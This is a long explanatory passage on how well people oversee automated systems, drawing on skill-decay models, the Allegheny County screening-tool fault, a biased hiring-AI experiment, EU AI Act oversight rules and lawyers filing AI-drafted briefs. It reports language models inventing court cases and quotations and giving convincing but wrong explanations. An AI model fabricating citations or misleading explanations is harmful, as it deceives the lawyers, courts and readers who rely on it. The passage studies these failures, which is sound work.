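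The pilots were still good at reading instruments and controlling the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner called this "flat-out intellectual work", according to Inside Science. The researchers suggest that how well pilots keep these mental skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is flying.

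The study had only 16 pilots and no record of their flying before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill each pilot had lost. But the weaker skills are the ones a checker needs most. A pilot has to know where the aircraft should be to notice that the autopilot is heading the wrong way, and skill at handling the controls doesn't help with that.

Pilots' manual flying can suffer too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did.

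### Rules that require practice

US rules require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to have some recent practice. Gan and Gan report that a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

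The reactor rules come closer to Bainbridge's concern than the airline rule does. The airline rule counts takeoffs and landings, but Casner's pilots had most trouble keeping a mental picture of the flight. A reactor operator can spend a whole shift watching a plant run normally without diagnosing anything, so hours alone don't maintain diagnostic skill, but the emergency exercises might.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. In 2016, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots were flying by hand.

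### How a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why an organisation might let its people's skills decline even if it fully understands the danger. In the model, people and an automated checker look for the same errors. Skill fades without practice or training, both of which cost money, and the automated checker sometimes stops working.

The model measures skill by the square of d′, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, because independent evidence adds up in that form:

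d′² (total) = d′² (untrained person) + K + d′² (automated checker)

K is the skill that training and practice add. A person with a d′ of 1 and a machine with a d′ of 2 have a combined d′ of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2.

Suppose training could raise a person's own d′² from 1.25 to 2.25, and that the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The equation then gives these detection rates:

| Automated checker | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
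|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 44% |
| Weak (d′ = 1.5) | 59% | 68% |
| Strong (d′ = 4) | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The same training helps people catch 14 more errors in every 100 when there is no automated checker, 9 more with a weak one and 0.2 more with a strong one. While a strong checker is working, it leaves hardly anything for a skilled person to find, so an organisation that has one will spend less on skill.

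Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training would minimise the combined cost of errors and maintaining skill for each of three organisations. The organisations differ only in the quality of their automated checkers, and each has had a long period without an outage.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
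|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organisation catches nearly every error until the checker fails, and then misses almost four in five. People without specialised training would catch 12.6%, so its staff are not much better than beginners at that point. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining them immediately.

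These results come from a model, not measurements, and Gan and Gan chose its costs, rate of skill loss and frequency of outages for illustration. The colonoscopy studies don't confirm the numbers, and the Polish doctors still worked without AI on many days, unlike staff who never practise. The argument also assumes that a better machine makes human skill less useful while the machine is working. Some tools make it more useful, because it takes an expert to interpret what they show.

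The organisation with the strong checker is not being foolish either. Over a long period, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. But it misses 41.3% during outages, which make up a fifth of the time, so about 94% of its missed errors occur then. This may be acceptable if errors are equally common at all times and do similar amounts of harm. It is much less acceptable if whatever disables the checker also causes errors, as a major software change might.

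An organisation can instead set a minimum detection rate for outages. In the model, ensuring that people can always catch at least half of the errors on their own adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strong checker. An organisation can also tell staff to flag more readily during an outage. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises their initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%, but quadruples the false alarms that someone has to deal with.

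### Waiting for training to take effect

Starting to retrain people when the checker fails doesn't help with the errors that arrive before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organisation needs a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training begins to help four periods after the failure. Staff who start at exactly 1 will have fallen below the requirement by the next period:

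1 → 0.90 → 0.81 → 0.729

Staff must start with a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, to still be at the required level of 1 for the fourth decision, the last before the training takes effect. The power is three because they lose skill three times between the first decision and the fourth. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to help, staff must start with 1/q^(L−1) times the required skill.

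The reserve needed grows quickly with the delay. If training took 13 periods, staff would need to start at about 3.5. They would need less if other trained people would arrive sooner, or if checking by hand during the outage kept their skills up. The 10% loss and the length of a period are hypothetical, so an organisation would have to measure how fast its staff's skills fade before using the formula.

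### Testing the checkers

An organisation has to test its staff without the automated checker to find out whether they could manage without it. Gan and Gan propose using cases the staff haven't seen before and whose right answers other people have established independently. If real errors are too rare, the organisation can plant errors in outputs it has otherwise verified. The test must also include correct outputs, so that it measures false alarms as well as misses.

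A test with seeded errors measures only how well people find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If the automated checker is most likely to fail when the work changes, the test should include unfamiliar cases, since these are what people will face. Some errors can't be planted in real work. A hospital can't put a polyp in a patient, but it could ask doctors to find polyps in recorded examinations. This would test whether they notice polyps on the screen, but not whether they move the camera well enough to bring them into view.

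Testing people with and without the automated checker, and testing the checker alone, can also show whether people use it well. Suppose staff have a d′ of 1.645 on their own and the checker has a d′ of 2.5. By the model's equation, together they should reach 2.99. If they reach only 2.6, about a third of the checker's potential contribution is lost. People may be deferring to it when they know better, or both may be missing the same errors. If the checker's own score falls on recent cases, it may be failing unnoticed.

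Small tests measure checking skill only roughly. With 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones, a measured d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that is consistent with a detection rate from about 31% to 69%. Such a test can distinguish staff who catch half of the errors from staff who catch 90%, but it can't detect a small decline from one month to the next. To measure how fast skill fades, an organisation has to use more cases, combine results from several people or leave longer between tests. It also needs a record of how much unaided checking each person did between tests.

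Planting errors in everyday work can reduce people's trust in the machine. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work. An organisation can limit the loss of trust by planting few errors and telling staff afterwards which ones were not the machine's fault. It also has to remove any planted error that staff miss before it does harm. A separate test does not reduce trust in the machine, but people know that they are being tested and will probably check more carefully than usual.

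## Child-welfare screening and hiring: officials overseeing algorithmic advice

From 2016 to 2019, a software fault gave officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores, much as a test with planted errors would have. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The staff who take the calls decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether someone will report the children again and whether the authorities will take them from their home.

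The tool uses county records, such as those on earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice and public benefits, and displays a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. If any child's predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decide not to investigate the report if a supervisor approves.

Because of the fault, the tool read many entries in the records as zero, so a family with several earlier cases could look like a family with none. The score was usually too low, though sometimes it was too high.

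### What staff did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores staff had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from the 19 months before the tool's introduction and the 17 months after, excluding those that staff had no choice about, such as reports of sexual abuse. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have produced with the right inputs. The recalculated score is also a prediction and may be wrong about the child.

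Staff paid attention to the tool but did not always follow it. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%.

| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Reports that got the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
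| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff were much better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. They screened in about the same share of reports that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. When the tool applied the label by mistake, they followed it more than half the time.

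Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how well the staff separated wrong scores from right ones. For scores of 11 to 15 that were too low, d′ was about 0.8, counting a decision to screen in as flagging the score. For the mandatory label, d′ was about 0.3, counting a refusal to investigate as flagging the label and assuming that between a tenth and a third of the labels were wrong. Both values are far below the 2.12 of Ruth, the imaginary checker. But the staff were deciding about families, not grading scores, and they had to consider things the score didn't cover, such as a recent investigation of the family.

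The extra investigations seem to have reached families who needed help. Among visited families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The social workers may have been responding to the same family history that the tool had missed, so this evidence isn't fully independent.

### Correcting a score without noticing the fault

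None of this shows that staff noticed the errors. Someone who ignored the score and read the family's records would also have screened in more of the families with low scores, because the records contained the history that the tool had read as zero. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that staff did not know about the fault, which lasted about two and a half years, until February 2019. During that time, their decisions on individual families offset some of its effects.

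The tool displayed only a score, without an explanation or the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the screen had listed the inputs. A worker who had just read about three earlier cases would probably have been puzzled to see "earlier cases: 0". But staff might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, in which case they would have missed more of the low scores.

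### Why they did better than people in experiments

The medical students who used faulty prescribing alerts missed most of the dangerous drugs that the software failed to flag. The hotline staff had several advantages over them. They had time, they had spoken to the caller, and they could look up the family in the county's records, where the entries were correct. Cheng and Chouldechova report that a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the write-up, and that the score appears only after the worker has entered the case information. By then the worker has usually heard enough to form an opinion.

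They also had the authority to disagree. They could screen in a low-scoring report on their own, but needed a supervisor's approval to screen out one with the mandatory label, which may be one reason they corrected low scores more often. Another possible reason is that failing to investigate a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts that found the opposite pattern. Judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were too harsh by mistake, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Both patterns may arise because people are most alert to the errors they most fear making.

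Experience is a less convincing explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff coped because they had learned to make these decisions without a score, and asked whether later recruits would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers, who handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool was introduced, with 16 junior workers who started later and 49 temporary workers.

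Juniors followed the score slightly more closely than seniors. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point raised the chance of screening in by 0.8 percentage points among seniors and 1.1 among juniors, a difference between the lowest and highest scores of about 15 points for seniors and 21 for juniors. But all three groups made up for low scores equally well. On reports without the mandatory label, a score that was too low raised the screen-in rate by 14 points among seniors, 15 among juniors and 14 among temporary workers. With so few people, the study could have missed a difference of a few points. Newcomers may also have learned to read the records from senior colleagues, who will no longer be there to advise them after they retire.

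The follow-up also makes the staff's achievement look smaller. At any displayed score, staff screened in reports whose score was too low 27 percentage points more often than reports whose score was correct. When the researchers adjusted for the allegations, the people involved, the supervisor and the month, the difference fell to 12 points, so these factors accounted for more than half of the apparent correction. Scores that were too high reduced the screen-in rate by less than 4 points.

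Most of the displayed scores were also right or nearly right, so staff rarely had a large error to correct. The fault didn't affect families at random, since a family with no history had little data for the tool to lose. Staff could also consult the correct records, which would not have helped if the records had been wrong or the model had given some fact too much weight. Cheng and Chouldechova stress that they studied patterns in decisions and could not tell whether the decisions were good.

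### Hiring with a biased adviser

Recruiters and bank staff did much worse in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

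The applicants were real people who had done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The recruiters earned more if an applicant they hired had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if an applicant they lent to had paid back more.

The researchers trained two AIs to predict how applicants would do. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality but still used age, which EU law also treats as a ground of discrimination. About a third of the professionals saw the generic AI's recommendations, a third saw the fair AI's, and the rest had no AI advice. The researchers told those with the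 generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

People followed the two AIs equally often, but they didn't follow either much. Even when the two grades were two points apart, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it does better than people, rather than automation bias.

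Even so, the advice changed who was chosen. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI didn't remove people's existing bias over nationality.

These professionals had little to check the advice against, because they saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI used and had nothing like the hotline's phone calls and records. The payments also gave them a reason to accept biased advice if they thought it predicted performance. Real recruiters meet applicants and may face legal trouble for discriminating, so they could behave differently. But the 13 participants who joined interviews or group sessions afterwards said they saw their job as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge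 company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### Bias that no single case reveals

A hotline worker who sees a score of 3 for a family with a long history of neglect has some reason to doubt the score. When a hiring AI ranks a man above a woman, the recruiter has no such reason, because he may be the better applicant and bias shows only in the pattern across many decisions.

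Suppose an AI's advice raises the chance of choosing the man from 50% to 55% in pairs of a man and a woman. Someone who judges 12 such pairs will choose 6.6 men on average instead of 6, a difference nobody would notice in their own work. If 477 people, the number who had the generic AI, each judge 12 pairs, together they will choose about 286 more men than they would have without the advice. A personnel department that reviewed all 5,724 decisions would almost certainly notice the difference.

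Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which a company treats software as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the test. But a fair lottery for the seven places would also fail every time, because one sex would get at least four places and the other at most three.

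Larger numbers solve this problem. Compare fair software that invites 35% of all applicants with biased software that invites 40% of men and 30% of women. An overseer who knows only the totals, and uses them perfectly, could tell the two apart this well:

| Applicants of each sex | Best possible d′ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |

With 200 men and 200 women, the overseer could do as well as Ruth, but with ten of each, even someone who read the figures perfectly would do little better than guessing, and better training for whoever reviews a single shortlist can't change this.

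Even then, a gap in selection rates does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in relevant ways. In Allegheny County, for example, staff screened in reports about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same displayed score. The scoring fault had given white children too high a score more often, and the gap fell to 0.2 points once Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for whether each score was too high, too low or correct. They caution that race may still affect decisions in other ways, such as through the historical records that the tool uses.

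The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would give the interviewed professionals the feedback they wanted, but it requires someone to collect data on gender, nationality and other possible sources of bias. EU law is especially strict about some kinds of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act lets organisations that use AI process these kinds of data to detect bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

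### What European law requires, and from when

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person consents.

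Having someone click "approve" doesn't necessarily exempt an employer or bank from Article 22. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the bureau's automated score was itself a decision when a bank made the final choice about the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court focused on whether the final choice was decisively based on the score, even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise.

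The AI Act goes further and requires oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

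Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users of such searches, if they consider the rule disproportionate. Requiring people to verify a match "separately" also does not fully rule out the mistake in the Mayfield case, where the second fingerprint examiner knew the first one's answer.

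Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for recruitment, credit and similar systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: no solely automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
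| AI Act Article 14, two-person confirmation of biometric matches | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. A system already on the market before its date falls under the rules only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. An employer could therefore keep using hiring software already on the market in 2026 for years without the Act's oversight duties applying to it.

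The amendment also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures that support staff learning. This doesn't lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems, who must still be competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The GDPR may change too. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments to it in October 2026, but that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position.

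### A law that mentions automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and calls this tendency automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in the Act's drafting history of why it names only this one. Warning overseers only about trusting AI too much may encourage them to trust it too little, which was the more common mistake in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

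Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty to deal with automation bias should fall on deployers as well as providers. The provider controls the design of the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the time allowed for each case, the training and the consequences of a mistake, all of which can affect how much people rely on a machine. They therefore think Article 26, which doesn't mention automation bias, should oblige deployers to deal with it.

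Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a paragraph in the manual does not satisfy Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The simulated flights support this reading, since students who had learned about automation bias still missed as many unannounced events as the others.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. A regulator can't observe awareness, and one bad decision doesn't prove that the overseer relied too much on the machine, since careful people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could consider how long the overseer spent on each decision and what the company had told the overseer about the bias. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does.

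Some systems may also avoid the duty. The Act doesn't treat certain systems as high-risk if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, and providers decide for themselves whether this exception applies. A company could say its software only supports recruiters, even if recruiters accept nearly everything it suggests.

### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

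Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that policies calling for people to oversee algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 of these policies. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and add their own biases. Yet he argues that the promise of a person checking every decision reassures the public and lets an agency adopt an algorithm that would otherwise seem too flawed to use. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

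Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it. They would have to provide evidence that any human oversight they plan will work, and submit the proposal to democratic review.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports his first step, and the Allegheny study partly contradicts it. Hotline staff made up for many of the low scores, so officials with good information and enough time can reduce the harm from a faulty algorithm. But the staff did so without discovering the fault, and a county would be unlikely to promise the public that kind of protection.

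Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that human oversight has the advantage of making somebody answerable, which is close to what Green fears. An AI system can't compensate a victim, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. In their example, a doctor who confirms an AI's diagnosis is accountable if the treatment harms the patient. This is reasonable if the doctor could have found the mistake, but if the hospital allows 30 seconds for each case, the doctor is accountable for a decision that the hospital made. Corrêa and colleagues do criticise the AI Act for a related weakness, its lack of rules on oversight at the level of the organisation.

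### Conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but think the answer is to specify what overseers need. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz and colleagues, sets four conditions. Overseers need enough power to change the system's behaviour or its effects, and access to the relevant facts. They also need self-control, meaning the ability to act on their own judgement, which an exhausted person may lack. Finally, their intentions must fit the role, which rules out someone who only wants to clear the queue.

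The hotline staff came fairly close to meeting these conditions for individual families. They could overrule the score, and they had the records and about half an hour. But they lacked the facts about the fault itself, because nobody had given them the recalculated scores or a list of the errors. The recruiters and bankers had complete control over their choices, but they knew no more about the applicants than the generic AI did and were paid for picking the best performers.

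Gaube and colleagues build these conditions into a definition. They count oversight as effective only if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe, so having a person present isn't enough. They also distinguish three tasks that organisations may want an overseer to do. The easiest is to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Catching its errors is harder. It is harder still to rely on the system when, and only when, reliance is warranted, so that person and machine together do better than either alone. The hotline staff were supposed to do the last of these, but the county's label for high scores suggests that it mainly wanted them to comply.

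This framework also divides oversight among several people. In a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, for example, a radiologist checks each scan, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the software's accuracy. In Allegheny County, someone could similarly have compared a sample of displayed scores with the records every month. That person should have quickly noticed an input that was nearly always zero, without needing to know anything about child abuse.

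Langer, Baum and Schlicker's proposal to measure hits and false alarms would show whether such arrangements work, provided the test matches the task. A county could test whether hotline staff catch wrong scores by replaying recorded calls with some of the scores altered. It could not do this with live calls, since a wrong score might leave a child in danger, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial of this kind would be unethical. A company testing whether its personnel department catches discrimination would have to present whole batches of decisions, some of them biased, with enough applicants for the bias to be visible.

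Green and his critics both want evidence that oversight works. Without it, Green would not let an agency adopt the algorithm, whereas Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do when effective oversight is impossible. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum detection rate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best approach, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

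## Checking text, code and proofs written by language models

Language models sometimes invent court cases when they draft legal arguments, and lawyers keep citing these cases in court, although they could easily look up whether a case exists. Bias in a hiring AI is harder to check, because a recruiter can't detect it from one pair of applicants.

In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of incidents involving invented citations, explains how they arise. Legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily produce one that looks just like a genuine citation but refers to no real case. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to check it.

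Research tools made for lawyers seem to be more reliable than ordinary chatbots, but they also make things up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools which search a legal database before answering still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better.

### A brief with 14 invented cases

On 20 June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark lawsuit against his client. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. Two days later, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors, which also included quotations that did not appear in the real cases Feldman cited.

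In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts Feldman's sworn testimony that he had put his brief through three rounds of review by AI programs but had not checked the citations himself. When he had time, he went to a law library with free access to the main legal databases, but this time he didn't. He suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors, but Failla did not believe him. Wherever the errors came from, nearly a quarter of the cases in the brief were still fake after three reviews. Feldman had admitted to MacMull that his tools did not verify citations from Westlaw, one of those databases. Repeating a review gives little protection if it doesn't compare the citations with the actual cases.

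Someone who looked up five of the brief's 60 cases at random would have had a 75% chance of finding at least one fake. Looking up ten would have raised the chance to 95%.

MacMull wasn't trying to defeat Feldman's argument, because his own client also wanted the lawsuit dismissed. He told Feldman that he would have a professional duty to report the errors if Feldman didn't, and four days after his first email he wrote to the judge. Unlike a voter who reports a misprinted ballot, MacMull could easily prove his complaint. When Feldman later cited another case that didn't exist, anyone who opened the volume at the page he gave would have found a criminal appeal.

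In February 2026, Failla entered judgment against Feldman's client because the lawyer had failed to check. In October she ordered Feldman to personally pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

### Why lawyers don't look

Time pressure is one reason, and Feldman was not the only lawyer who left the checking to software. In a Louisiana case that The Straits Times describes, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude, which had produced them, to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

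Some lawyers say they checked citations when they evidently had not. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a ruling about a lawyer who said she compared citations with legal databases by hand. The judge called this obviously false, because such a check would have exposed each fake instantly. As with the Georgia voters, people's accounts of their own checking are unreliable here.

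Judges, who are supposed to catch these errors, can also make them. A law clerk at a federal court in Mississippi used AI to draft an order, and the court issued it with an invented appeal decision and statements from people who did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court took the case away from the judge in October 2026.

### What 2,334 cases can and can't show

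*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to that point. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks that invented material is not a major problem in the courts.

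Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it covers errors that somebody caught and a judge then wrote about. Nobody knows how many briefs contained errors that everyone missed, or how many lawyers used AI and checked its work properly, so the database can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The figures also lag behind current practice. For example, more than seven months passed between Feldman's brief and the judgment against his client.

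Many of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Someone without a lawyer may not know that an AI can invent a case, or how to check whether a case exists.

The decline may also partly reflect a change in the kind of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass a database search and perhaps a quick skim. To catch that error, a lawyer has to read and understand the decision. If better models mostly eliminate invented cases, the remaining errors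 will be harder to check. They already make up a large share of the total. LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real ones and 20% as false quotations.

### Explanations that persuade

A reader who doubts a model's answer can ask the model to explain it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people tell true claims from false ones. Each of 80 online workers judged 20 claims, half of them false. One claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation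 that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| What workers saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |

Workers given explanations took about one minute per claim, while those given passages took two and a half, and the two groups were equally accurate overall. But when the explanation was wrong, workers who saw it did worse than people given neither explanations nor passages. They spent about as long on these claims as on the rest, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

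If disagreeing with ChatGPT counts as flagging its answer, these workers had a hit rate of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 13%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.8, which means the workers were reluctant to flag answers. Accepting every answer would have made them slightly more accurate.

At the rates in the table, people would judge claims more accurately with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. But with explanations they would still catch only 35% of the model's mistakes, and perhaps fewer if they came to trust it more. Explanations are the better choice when an occasional mistake does little harm, but a lawyer who is responsible for every citation can't rely on them.

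### Newer experiments on trusting AI

Later experiments have found similar habits in people using more recent systems. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes several, including one by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School, who gave participants feedback after each task and cash for correct answers. Both made people less likely to follow a faulty AI, but many still did. The medical students who received faulty alerts while prescribing drugs got no such feedback, and most lawyers get none unless someone catches their mistakes.

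Warnings had a narrower effect in an experiment at Boston University. The researchers warned some students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave all the students both kinds of task. The warned students verified its summaries more often than the others did, but not its mathematics. Some said they had trusted its mathematical ability from the start, and others said they ran out of time. Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes may therefore do little to make a lawyer check its work if the lawyer believes it is good at the task or is close to a deadline.

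People also don't seem to find true arguments more trustworthy than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. True arguments had no consistent advantage across several leading models. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy, and afterwards reported more trust in AI.

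This was an experiment on persuasion, and nobody asked the participants to look for errors. Still, it suggests that a reader's sense of having learned something is a poor test of whether a text is right. Correcting the participants afterwards reversed the effect.

### Explanations that let the reader check

Most explanations don't help people catch errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may help engineers repair the AI, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the answer is right.

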